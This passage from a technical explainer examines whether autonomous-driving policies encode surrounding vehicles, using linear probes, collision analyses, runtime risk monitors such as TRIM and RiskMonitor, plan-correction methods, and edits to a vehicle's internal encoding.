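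The probes divide a 100-metre square around the ego vehicle into an 8 × 8 grid, with cells 12.5 metres wide. Separate probes predict which cell a vehicle will occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. For each cell, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that cell that are correct, and recall is the share of vehicles ending up there that the probe places there. The F1 score combines them:

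$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The researchers average F1 over the cells with equal weight, so a probe cannot score well by predicting only the busiest cells. Random guessing would score at most about 1.6%.

### Other vehicles are harder to read than the ego vehicle

For the behaviour-cloning policy, the F1 score for surrounding vehicles stayed below 10%, while the score for the ego vehicle's future was over 50%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the ego vehicle always starts at the centre of the grid and the policy receives its goal, which leaves fewer plausible answers. The gain over raw input is a fairer measure. With 80,000 training scenes and a one-second prediction, that gain was 17 percentage points for the ego vehicle and 6 for the others.

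The next table shows the gains for surrounding vehicles in percentage points of F1. The "early minus late" column shows how much better the probe did at one-second predictions on an early layer of the behaviour-cloning policy than on a late one.

| Training scenes | Behaviour cloning, 1 s | Behaviour cloning, 4 s | Early minus late layer | Reinforcement learning, 1 s | Reinforcement learning, 4 s |
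|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 5,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 20,000 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 40,000 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | – | – |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | – | – |

With behaviour cloning, the one-second gain rose as the number of training scenes grew to 10,000, then levelled off at about 6 points. The policy's vehicle collision rate on unseen scenes also levelled off. It fell from 18.3% with 100 training scenes to 7.3% with 5,000, and was still 7.3% with 80,000.

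Some of the early rise may come from the probes rather than the policies, because the probes' training data grew from 235,000 examples to 140 million over the same range. Subtracting the raw-input score corrects for this only if extra data help both probes equally.

The gains also varied by type of movement. With 80,000 scenes, the probe's one-second accuracy was higher than the raw-input probe's by 11.5 points for vehicles going straight, 8.3 for turning vehicles and 5.2 for reversing ones. Straight and uncategorised paths make up more than 80% of the data and reversing less than 1%, so the policy encoded the most common types of movement best.

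Linear probes could read less information about other vehicles from later layers of the behaviour-cloning policy than from earlier ones. This gap peaked at 1.6 points with 10,000 scenes and then shrank to 0.5, although Jeon and colleagues describe it as widening with scale. For the ego vehicle, the late layer did better at one second once the policy had trained on at least 5,000 scenes, but the early layer still did better at four seconds. The researchers suggest that the network discards information about other vehicles as it shifts to planning. It might instead rearrange the information into a form that a linear probe cannot read, or copy it into the ego vehicle's token, where a probe of the other vehicle's token would miss it.

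The reinforcement-learning results show that a higher probe score does not necessarily mean a safer policy. As the number of training scenes rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the policy's vehicle collision rate fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, but its vectors also came to contain less readable information about where traffic would be. Its one-second gain fell from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and its four-second gain fell from 6.8 points to slightly below zero. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy came to focus on the near future, perhaps because its input covers only the current moment, while the behaviour-cloning policy's input covers five successive ones.

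SMART's gain at one second was similar to that of the largest behaviour-cloning policy, and it held steady or rose slightly out to four seconds. But SMART receives 11 past moments, and its probe covers only the nearest vehicle, so its training method may not explain the advantage.

These low scores do not contradict earlier work on traffic forecasting models. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) found that linear probes could read motion features from such models with high accuracy, but those probes had to tell opposite features apart, which is easier than choosing among 64 future positions. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) also uses linear probes, to test whether information about speed can be read from vision-language models.

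### Near is not the same as approaching

Most vehicles in a scene do not affect what the ego vehicle should do, so an average score over all of them can hide a failure on one that does. Jeon and colleagues therefore compared the probe's advantage with each vehicle's distance from the ego vehicle one second later. The advantage is how much more probability the probe gives to the correct cell than the raw-input probe does.

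With 100 training scenes, the probe's advantage depended little on distance, but with 10,000 or 80,000 it was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close. Among nearby vehicles, however, the advantage was not reliably larger for those that were approaching. For example, suppose two cars are both 20 metres away, and in a second one will be 11 metres away and the other 29. The first is much more likely to require braking, but the policies did not reliably encode it better.

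The training data may explain why scale helped with one distinction and not the other, though the experiment does not show this. A policy can identify a distant car from its position alone, and giving little weight to distant cars is right in almost every recorded scene. To detect that a car is approaching, it has to combine position with velocity. Whether a car is approaching changes the correct action in only a few scenes, because most recordings show uneventful driving. Adding ordinary scenes therefore gives the policy many more examples of irrelevant distant cars, but few more of dangerous nearby ones.

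Training a network to predict collisions may help. Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, trained a video network on dashcam clips from a collection in which half of the videos lead to a collision or near-collision. Linear probes were best at distinguishing approach from retreat when applied to the network's intermediate layers, and best at predicting whether a collision would follow when applied to its final layers. The network classifies clips and does not drive, and Zhou measured approach from movement in the centre of the image, not from the path of a particular vehicle. The result still suggests that a network can encode approach in a readable form when its training task depends on detecting approach.

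### The last second before a collision

Jeon and colleagues next looked at simulated runs that ended in a collision. For each cell of the grid, they compared the probe's average probability in a ten-step window before the collision, $w$, with its average over whole episodes, $a$:

$$\text{change in signal} = \frac{w - a}{a}$$

If a cell's average probability is 0.02 over whole episodes and 0.05 before collisions, the relative change is 1.5, or a 150% increase. The researchers mapped these changes at four, three, two and one seconds before impact. If a policy detects the danger early, the map should show a strong increase around the other vehicle several seconds before the collision.

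For behaviour cloning, the signal was weak and spread out in the earlier maps, and became concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last ten steps (one second). The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but the evidence was much weaker. It had fewer collisions to analyse, so excluding every cell with fewer than 100 collision cases removed more of its map.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies encode the colliding vehicle too late to avoid it. Whether one second is too late depends on the closing speed and the brakes. If the car ahead holds a steady speed, the gap one second before impact equals the closing speed $\Delta v$ multiplied by one second. By the braking-distance formula given earlier, an ego vehicle that brakes at $a_b$ can still avoid the collision if

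$$\Delta v \leq 2a_b \times 1\ \text{second}$$

Braking at 8 metres per second squared one second before impact can prevent a collision at closing speeds of up to 16 metres per second. At 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 8 metres per second. Delays in the computer and brakes lower both limits. Some of these collisions may therefore have been avoidable even in the last second. If so, the policy also failed to brake hard enough once the signal appeared.

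Part of the late increase could also occur without any prediction. A car about to hit the ego vehicle is already close to it, so a probe that reflected only the car's current position would favour the same cells. The earlier maps are more informative, but their meaning depends on which probe produced them. Four seconds before impact, a four-second probe should point to the cells next to the ego vehicle, but a one-second probe should not, even if the policy predicts perfectly, because the other car will still be some distance away one second later. Jeon and colleagues do not state which probe each map uses.

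A comparison with similar encounters that ended safely would also help. If the signal appears just as late when the policy brakes in time, the delay cannot explain the collisions.

### Readable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that information is present in a vector, but not that the policy uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that later layers may never access some of the information that earlier processing leaves in a representation.

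*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a mathematical example that can be restated in driving terms. Let $Z$ be 1 if the car ahead is braking and 0 if it is not, and suppose the policy's last internal vector contains $Z$ exactly. The policy gives "keep speed" a score of 0 and "brake" a score of $Z - 2$, then takes the action with the higher score. The score for braking is always −1 or −2, so the policy never brakes, even though a probe could read $Z$ perfectly from the internal vector or from the scores.

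Real planners show a milder version of this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that uses one front camera. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of the planner's internal vectors as a combination of a few active features. The camera image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in these features, less than the route instruction (26.1%) or the ego vehicle's past motion (24.0%). Interactions between the image and the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%.

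Gagvani and colleagues then edited the images to turn green lights red, or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. In a separate test, they amplified each of those features and measured the effect on braking. The direction of the effect matched in 61% of cases, but the correlation between the two measurements was only 0.172. A feature's response to a pedestrian was therefore a poor predictor of how much it affected braking.

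The comparison can be even starker when a model's input already contains the facts a probe looks for. In *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?*, Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2026) studied models that predict how a vehicle will respond to its steering and pedals. These models encode the ego vehicle's motion and include no traffic, so they provide no direct evidence about missed vehicles, but the study does test whether information a probe can read leads to good decisions.

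Each model compresses half a second of 22 signals, including position, speed and rotation, into 64 numbers. The 90 trained versions cover six simulated vehicles and five training conditions. Small networks trained on those 64 numbers recovered about 97% of the variation in six quantities that describe the vehicle's motion. Untrained models with the same structure did slightly better, at more than 98%, and beat the trained version in 89 of 90 comparisons. The six quantities were already in the input, so a model only had to preserve them.

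Spotorno and colleagues next used the models to choose among five to seven slightly different commands. They scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best command and 1 for the worst. The models' average regret was 0.549 and 0.575 in the two training conditions. Leaving the original command unchanged gave 0.194, so the models' choices were worse than making no change, even though their vectors described the vehicle's current state almost perfectly.

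A model that forecasts accurately can still choose badly, because it can be wrong about how the outcome depends on its actions. The paper illustrates this with the function $f_n(x) = \sin(n^2x)/n$. As $n$ grows, the function gets closer to zero everywhere, but its slope at $x = 0$, which equals $n$, increases without limit. A forecast with this error would be very accurate for large $n$ but badly wrong about the effect of a small change in steering.

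An untrained baseline would probably matter less for Jeon and colleagues' probes, because a network has to work out future positions from the input. The network's structure also stayed the same as the training data grew, so it is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 2 to 7 points, though it could explain much of the 2-point gain at 100 scenes. Jeon and colleagues also changed the vehicle tokens directly to test whether the policies use the information, as the section on editing a vehicle's encoding describes.

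### A failed probe does not show that information is absent

A linear probe can miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated form. For example, suppose one number in a token is +1 if a car is to the left of the ego vehicle and −1 if it is to the right. Another number is +1 if the car is moving left and −1 if it is moving right. The car is moving towards the ego vehicle's lane when the two numbers have opposite signs. No weighted sum can separate these cases from the others, so if all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe is right only 75% of the time. The network's next layer could still compute the answer from the two numbers.

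*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined a model that generates traffic scenarios. A linear probe explained 95% of the variation in one starting coordinate, but the model encoded the timing of manoeuvres in a non-linear form spread across many numbers, which linear probes read much less well. The low scores for surrounding vehicles in Jeon and colleagues' study could therefore understate what the policies encode.

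A more powerful probe could find such information, but it might also compute the answer itself. Given a car's position and velocity, for example, a large network can learn to predict the car's path even if the policy never does. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes the concern that complex probes infer features that the original network does not use. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes a check called a control task, in which researchers test how well the same kind of probe can learn an unrelated task. If the probe does well on that task too, its success on the real task is weaker evidence of what the network encodes.

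Even a simple probe may rely on a different fact from the one it is meant to read. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from language models, where a probe for grammatical category may instead detect particular words. A probe for a car's future position could similarly rely on the car's current lane, because most cars stay in their lane. It would then fail when a car cuts in, which is when the prediction matters most.

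### What a 12.5-metre cell hides

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the grid cells also limits what they could detect. A cell 12.5 metres wide covers about three lanes. A car 14 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's lane can share a cell with a car 24 metres ahead and two lanes to the left, and a probe that confuses the two still gets a perfect score. If the ego vehicle is closing on the first car at 10 metres per second, it has to brake at about 3.6 metres per second squared to avoid it, but it can safely pass the second without braking.

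The grid can also separate cars whose positions differ too little to matter. With eight cells across and the ego vehicle at the centre, a cell boundary runs down the middle of the vehicle's path. A car slightly left of that line and a car slightly right of it are in different cells, even though both are directly in the way.

Braking is especially hard to detect. If the car ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared, after one second it is only 2 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. That moves it into a different cell in about 16% of cases, assuming it is equally likely to start anywhere within a cell. In the other 84%, the probe can give the same correct answer whether the policy predicts the braking or misses it completely.

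After two seconds, if the car has not stopped, the difference is 8 metres, which changes the cell in about 64% of cases. This makes the two-second probe a better test of whether a policy anticipates braking. But for the behaviour-cloning policy with 80,000 training scenes, the probe's gain over raw input was only 3.1 points, about half the one-second gain. Jeon and colleagues suggest probes that predict continuous positions instead of cells. These could measure the error in metres and show whether it is larger for cars that are about to brake.

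## Whether an undetected vehicle leaves a usable trace

Unlike the policies that Jeon and colleagues probed, a policy that relies on a real detector may receive no report of a nearby car. A repair to the policy's internal vectors can then use only the effect the car had on them, and it may have had none.

### The information limit

Let $V$ be 1 if there is an unreported car ahead and 0 if there is not. Let $S$ be the sensor data, $H$ the representation that a repair reads, and $C$ the correction it computes. The car can affect each of these only through the one before it:

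$$V \rightarrow S \rightarrow H \rightarrow C$$

According to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, no step in such a chain can add information about $V$:

$$I(V;C) \leq I(V;H) \leq I(V;S)$$

Here $I(V;H)$ is the mutual information between $V$ and $H$, which measures how much knowing $H$ reduces uncertainty about $V$. If the representation $H$ is identical with and without the car, $I(V;H)$ is zero. $I(V;C)$ must then be zero too, so the correction $C$ cannot depend on whether the car is there.

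For example, suppose a detector's output is identical at 1,000 moments, and at 10 of them an unreported car is ahead. A monitor that reads only this output has to treat all 1,000 alike. Always braking would cause 990 false alarms, and never braking would miss all 10 cars. Braking at random 30% of the time would catch about 3 of the cars and cause about 297 false alarms.

A monitor can still use context. If detectors miss more cars at busy junctions than on open roads, it makes sense to slow down at busy junctions. But the car would then slow down just as much at a busy junction where the detector had missed nothing.

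The inequality also assumes that the correction uses only $H$. A correction that also uses earlier frames or data from a second sensor may have information that $H$ lacks.

### Absent, undecoded or unusable

Information about a car can be absent from one representation but present in an earlier one. In UniAD, for example, a repair could use signs of an untracked car in the bird's-eye-view grid. If a truck hides the car completely, the current camera images contain no trace of it, and the information has to come from another source, such as radar, frames recorded before the truck blocked the view, a roadside camera, or a radio message from the hidden car. If the car is visible but too small for the detector at its usual resolution, checking at a higher resolution may be enough.

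Information about the car can also be present but undecoded, meaning that the representation changes when the car is there but no part of the system turns that change into a detection. A new network trained on the same vectors might recover that information without new sensor data.

Information about an undetected car may reach the planner in a form that its fixed weights cannot use. Suppose the planner's first layer multiplies an incoming vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the car's presence changes $h$ by $d$. The layer's output then changes by $Wd$. If $Wd = 0$, the car has no effect on the plan. In the simplest case, $h$ has two numbers, the planner uses only the first, and the car affects only the second. Adding the second number to the first would at least let the car influence the plan without changing the planner's weights.

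In simulation, a researcher can check whether the information is present by running the same scene with and without the car and comparing the vectors. The studies below use recorded driving or ordinary simulated runs instead, so their evidence is less direct.

### Signs of a miss inside a frozen detector

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, looked for signs of missed objects in a detector's activations, the numbers its layers compute. They froze CenterPoint, a lidar detector whose layers produce hundreds of grids of numbers, and summarised each grid by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network takes these summaries for four successive frames and estimates the probability that the detector is missing at least one road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side.

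This monitor's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen frame with a miss than to a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect monitor would score 1. The best version scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 when it could use only the current frame.

The monitor is too weak to be a useful alarm. Of the 6,019 nuScenes test frames, 918 contained a miss. To catch 95% of those, the monitor also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without a miss. Only about 18% of its alarms would then be correct, compared with about 15% if it flagged frames at random.

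TRIM's weak signal may partly reflect how crowded the scene is. A monitor based on the detector's own confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing, and Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects.

However, the summaries may lose some of the evidence. They discard positions, and one car covers so few grid cells that it barely changes the mean. By the data-processing inequality, the full activations contain at least as much information as the summaries, so missed objects may still leave a trace despite the low score. Adding summaries from a later layer lowered the AUROC to 0.692. An extra input cannot remove information, so this drop must come from how the monitor learned.

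### RiskMonitor

Xiong and colleagues monitor the planner instead of the detector. Their RiskMonitor estimates the probability of a collision from a frozen planner's tokens. For training, they compared each plan with the true positions of other road users and labelled it a collision if it would bring the ego vehicle within a metre of any of them in the next three seconds, so the label includes near misses. Between 7% and 8% of plans on nuScenes got this label.

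The token-only version, RiskMonitor-T, uses attention to combine the planning token with the vehicle tokens into one vector $z$, which it converts into a probability. RiskMonitor-G also receives geometry that the planner has already predicted. For each vehicle, this includes the distance between its predicted position and the ego vehicle's planned position at six future times, along with its size, heading and detection score. The geometry version computes

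$$p = \sigma\left(f(z) + \max_a r_a\right)$$

where $f$ is a small network, $r_a$ is a risk score for vehicle $a$, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. It uses the highest vehicle score because hitting one vehicle is enough for a collision.

Xiong and colleagues tested both versions on UniAD, VAD and two other camera-based planners, GenAD and SparseDrive. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.88 for the token-only version, 0.90 to 0.91 for the geometry version, and 0.72 to 0.79 for a fixed rule that checks whether the planner's forecasts overlap its plan.

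The benefit of the geometry is an example of undecoded information. The planner computes its forecasts from the same vehicle tokens that RiskMonitor-T reads, so the token-only version probably had access to much of the geometry but did not learn to extract it. Some of the geometry may be new information, because the planner adds each forecast to a detected position that the tokens may not fully preserve.

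False alarms are still frequent. Xiong and colleagues grouped consecutive alarms into events and consecutive collision labels into episodes. The geometry version caught 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. The test recordings total only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure how well the monitor works at a more practical rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

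### Collisions with objects the planner had not detected

Xiong and colleagues also separated the collisions by whether the planner had detected the object it was about to hit. They counted an object as detected if the planner output a vehicle with a score of at least 0.2 within two metres of the object's true position. In the table, a monitor catches a collision if it flags the plan when its threshold is set to flag 10% of collision-free plans. The counts of caught collisions are calculated from the published percentages.

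| | UniAD | VAD | GenAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with an undetected object | 40 of 376 | 96 of 463 | 58 of 457 | 58 of 445 |
| Caught by the token-only version | 5 (12.5%) | 41 (42.7%) | 28 (48.3%) | 30 (51.7%) |
| Caught by the geometry version | 7 (17.5%) | 72 (75.0%) | 37 (63.8%) | 45 (77.6%) |
| AUROC, token-only version | 0.831 | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.893 |
| AUROC, geometry version | 0.758 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.927 |
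| Collisions with a detected object, caught by the token-only version | 56.9% | 56.7% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| The same, caught by the geometry version | 78.8% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% |

On UniAD, the token-only version caught 5 of the 40 collisions, which is close to chance. Flagging 10% of all plans at random would catch about 4. The token-only version usually ranked these collisions above ordinary driving (AUROC 0.831), but rarely high enough to trigger an alarm at this threshold.

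On UniAD, a missed vehicle has no token or forecast for the monitor to read. With the other three planners, the geometry version receives the 100 highest-scoring candidates, however low their scores. These may include a car that counts as undetected because its score is only 0.15 or its box is three metres out of place. Some of the success with these planners may therefore involve cars that the planner scored low or put in the wrong place. Xiong and colleagues do not report how many such cases there were.

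The UniAD figures also leave out 1,369 of the 6,019 test frames because UniAD tracked no vehicles in them, so there were no vehicle tokens to read. This excludes the most complete failures, including any frames in which UniAD missed the only nearby car.

The samples are small, and neighbouring frames often show the same incident, so 40 collisions represent fewer than 40 independent events. On UniAD, the geometry version caught 5 percentage points more of the undetected-object collisions than the token-only version, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points fewer to 46 points more. The difference in the share caught was not statistically significant for any of the other three planners either, although the geometry version's AUROC was significantly higher for all three.

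### A trace of the vehicle, or only its context

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the tokens carry information about objects the planner did not detect, citing the scene in which UniAD's planning token attended to cars that its tracker had missed. But the AUROC figures compare undetected-object collisions with all collision-free driving, including waiting at lights and driving on empty roads. A monitor could rank the collisions higher because the ego vehicle was moving quickly or turning through dense traffic, even if the tokens contained no trace of the undetected object.

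Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, show how well a monitor can perform using such cues. They trained monitors to predict when VAD's planned path would be more than two metres, on average, from the path the human driver took. A monitor given VAD's internal planning vector of 512 numbers reached an AUROC of 0.868. Another, given only 24 numbers describing the ego vehicle's state, the navigation command and the planned path, reached 0.924. Adding the internal vector to those 24 numbers brought no statistically clear improvement.

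Path error depends partly on the planned path, so a monitor that reads the path has an advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on information missing from the 24 numbers, such as how close the plan came to other road users. Adding the internal vector still gave no clear improvement.

This makes it less likely that RiskMonitor's score on undetected objects reflects a trace of them, but doesn't rule it out. Advani and colleagues averaged over all failures, and a trace that helped only in the few cases with an undetected vehicle could disappear in that average. On UniAD, the token-only RiskMonitor was also not significantly better than a network that used only the planning token (AUROC 0.824 against 0.810), so the vehicle tokens added little there.

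A paired test would be more convincing. A researcher would render a scene in which UniAD's tracker misses a car, once with the car and once without it, keeping the ego vehicle's motion and the other traffic the same. If the monitor's score were higher with the car present, context could not explain the difference.

### Braking on an alarm in NeuroNCAP

Xiong and colleagues next connected the monitors to the brakes in NeuroNCAP's staged emergencies. UniAD drove until the estimated risk passed a threshold. The car then braked to a standstill, decelerating at no more than 6 metres per second squared, and kept the brakes on until the run ended. They ran each of the 20 scenarios 50 times, using a monitor that had not been trained on that scene. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

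| Other vehicle | UniAD alone | With token-only monitor | With geometry monitor | With fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Oncoming | 85.2% | 43.6% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% | 33.3% |

The fixed rule brakes when UniAD's forecast for a vehicle overlaps UniAD's own plan, so it can respond only to vehicles that UniAD has detected. It still achieved about three quarters of the geometry monitor's improvement. Most of the prevented collisions therefore probably involved vehicles that UniAD had detected but not avoided. The test provides good evidence that a monitor can compensate for that kind of failure, but it provides little evidence about undetected vehicles.

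In one run, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the ego vehicle. The token-only monitor predicted no crash, and the car hit the bus. During these runs, neither version of RiskMonitor could raise an alarm while UniAD was tracking nothing.

With oncoming vehicles, the token-only monitor nearly halved the collisions, while the fixed rule hardly reduced them. The tokens may contain signs of a fast-approaching car that are missing from UniAD's forecasts. But the monitor may simply have braked more readily.

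NeuroNCAP cannot measure the drawbacks of unnecessary braking, because every scenario is dangerous. A car that stopped at the start of each run would probably avoid most of the stationary vehicles too. In a related set of 28,025 planning steps from these scenarios, 50.4% of the plans led to a collision by the one-metre definition, compared with about 8% of UniAD's plans on nuScenes.

The geometry monitor flagged between 6.1% and 19.6% of the collision-free plans in the scenes that Xiong and colleagues used to set the thresholds, which give the best indication of its false-alarm rate. A run has about 11 planning steps, and a single alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms occurred independently at 10% of steps, the car would stop needlessly in about 69% of harmless runs. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so the actual rate of needless stops would be lower, but still far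 too high for ordinary driving. Xiong and colleagues describe the braking only as a proof of concept.

### Correcting the plan instead of the representation

Like RiskMonitor's braking, several other methods change the car's actions but not the policy's representation. They differ mainly in the information they require about the undetected vehicle.

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPARQ, which judges whether a plan is still safe after a perception failure. Its network receives the scene as the car perceived it, the proposed plan, and a separate perception monitor's estimate of the missed vehicle's position and velocity. If SPARQ rates the plan unsafe, it chooses a safer one from a set of alternatives. It can score about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds.

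To create training data, Chakraborty and colleagues removed a vehicle from a recorded nuPlan scene, ran a planner on the altered scene, and scored the resulting plan with the vehicle restored. On test scenes from Las Vegas, SPARQ identified 92% of the plans in the most dangerous category, and 72% of the plans it put in that category belonged there. A more cautious method, which rejects any plan that crosses the area the missed vehicle could reach, identified 99%, but only 30% of its warnings were correct.

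These results assume the perception monitor has found the vehicle. In the tests, SPARQ received the removed vehicle's state from the recording, so its accuracy does not reflect the errors a real monitor would make. TRIM could not serve as the monitor because it estimates whether something is missing but not where it is.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, keep the original policy frozen and add a correction to its output:

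$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the original plan in state $s$, $\delta(s)$ is a learned correction from a "residual branch", and $g(s)$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1. One network estimates whether the original policy would stay safe from the current state, and another estimates whether a correction could return the car to a state from which the original policy would stay safe. The gate opens when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1. It closes once the first estimate rises above 0.9, and the original policy then drives unchanged.

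In one nuPlan scenario, the original policy slowed for a red light and collided with a car entering from the side. The residual branch corrected the policy three times, for less than a second each time, which made the ego vehicle speed up slightly and pass before the other car reached it. The ego vehicle crashed when either of the first two corrections was removed.

The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of 1,708 scenarios. The edited policy stayed safe in 117 of those 244 (48.0%) and in 1,451 of the 1,464 that were already safe. Retraining the whole policy by reinforcement learning fixed a similar share of the unsafe scenarios (45.5%) but kept only 59.5% of the safe ones safe. Guan and Li prove that their method is safe as long as the car remains in a state it can recover from. They assume that the gate identifies those states exactly, but the working system relies on its networks'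 estimates.

Because nuPlan's standard tests supply true vehicle positions, these were probably failures of prediction or planning, not detection. The network that evaluates safety also takes the original policy's features as input, so a missed car that leaves those features unchanged cannot cause the gate to open.

ADReFT (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the original system unchanged. It reads a list of nearby objects and the planned path, estimates the danger, and can replace the throttle or brake command with a more cautious one. Cheng and colleagues first trained it to brake hard in the last three seconds before recorded collisions and whenever an obstacle was less than a metre away. They then used reinforcement learning to make its interventions milder.

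In tests in the CARLA simulator, ADReFT prevented 90.5% of collisions by Roach, a learned policy, and 78.5% of those by Pylot, a modular system. It also caused new failures in 5.5% of Roach's previously successful runs and 2.5% of Pylot's. The researchers gave both systems perfect perception from the simulator to exclude perception errors, so the results provide no evidence about undetected vehicles.

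New failures matter more in ordinary driving than in this test, where half of the runs ended in collisions. Suppose Roach crashed in 10 of 1,000 runs. At the measured rates, ADReFT would prevent about 9 of those crashes and cause about 54 new failures. It would reduce total failures only if Roach originally crashed in more than about 6% of runs. For Guan and Li's method, the threshold is about 2%. The successful runs in both tests may be harder than everyday driving, so these thresholds could be too high.

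*Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM-RCO, a system that takes control when part of the camera image is missing. A language model that accepts images estimates from the preceding frames what is in the missing region and how it is moving, then plans a short sequence of actions. A separate check stops the sequence if the missing region changes or a hazard comes too close.

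For the tests, the researchers used a detector to find and mask traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians or bicycles in CARLA's camera images, but they did not mask cars. With pedestrians masked, the average driving score of InterFuser, a policy that uses cameras and lidar, fell from 71.3 to 15.1. LLM-RCO raised it to 20.0, but the scores varied by about 5 or 6 points between runs, so the improvement is uncertain. With bicycles masked, LLM-RCO raised the score from 36.5 to 41.8.

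The mask also shows that something is missing and where. But if a detector overlooks a car in a normal-looking image, nothing is masked, so LLM-RCO never takes over.

### When no component has reported the vehicle

A vehicle that no component has reported may still have changed some of the system's internal numbers. Methods that read those numbers could, in principle, respond to the vehicle.

| Method | What it responds to | A vehicle that no component has reported |
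|---|---|---|
| TRIM | A frozen detector's activations | Can raise an alarm, but not say where the vehicle is |
| RiskMonitor | A frozen planner's tokens | Can raise an alarm if the tokens contain a trace; with UniAD, only while it tracks some other vehicle |
| Recoverability policy editing | The frozen policy's features | Could correct the plan if the features contain a trace, but Guan and Li did not test this |
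| SPARQ | A perception monitor's report | Cannot account for the vehicle until the monitor reports it |
| ADReFT | A list of objects and the planned path | Cannot respond to the vehicle unless it is on the list |
| LLM-RCO | A masked region of the image | Does not take over unless part of the image is missing |

These methods can't respond to the vehicle if it has changed none of the numbers they read, except by making the policy cautious in every scene that looks similar.

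An alarm without a position is hard to act on, because it doesn't show which way to steer and braking hard at every alarm would be dangerous. The alarm could instead trigger a high-resolution check or a second sensor, either of which might locate the vehicle. At TRIM's current accuracy, though, this would save little computation compared with checking every frame. Catching 95% of the frames with a miss would require the extra check on about 79% of all frames. Limiting the checks to about 28% of frames would catch only half of the misses.

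## Editing one vehicle's encoding inside the policy

When a policy encodes a vehicle but mispredicts its motion, a researcher can try to correct the encoding without changing the weights. Jeon and colleagues tried this with the three models they had probed. They altered the internal vector of a surrounding vehicle so that it indicated a different future position, then checked whether the ego vehicle's plan changed. As in the probing study, there is no detector, so the edit can correct wrong predictions but can't be used to find missed vehicles.

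### How the edit works

A linear probe has one row of weights for each cell of the grid. Each row is also a direction, and moving a vehicle's vector in that direction raises the cell's score. Jeon and colleagues use these directions to change what a vector predicts:

1. Choose a surrounding vehicle $o$ and take its vector $g_o$, which has 128 numbers, from an early layer.
2. Decide which cell the vehicle should occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. To correct a wrong prediction, use the vehicle's true future positions.
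3. Take the probe's direction for each of those cells, average the four directions, and multiply the average by a strength $\alpha$.
4. Add the result to $g_o$, leave the other vectors as they are, and run the remaining layers.
5. Read the new ego plan with a separate probe, trained to predict the ego vehicle's own future position.

As a formula, the edit is

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w_l^s$$

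where $S$ is the set of future times, $|S|$ is how many there are, and $w_l^s$ is the probe's direction for the chosen cell $l$ at time $s$.

For example, suppose each vector has only two numbers and there are two future times. The vehicle's vector is $g_o = (1, 0)$, and the directions for its correct cells are $(-0.4, 0.8)$ at one second and $(-0.6, 1.2)$ at two seconds. Their average is $(-0.5, 1)$. With $\alpha = 2$, the edit adds $(-1, 2)$, which gives $g'_o = (0, 2)$.

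The score for the correct cell rises from −0.4 to 1.6 at one second and from −0.6 to 2.4 at two seconds. Whether the probe now predicts that cell also depends on the other cells' scores. If there is only one other cell at one second, with direction $(1, 0)$, that cell's score falls from 1 to 0, and the probability of the correct cell rises from 20% to 83%.

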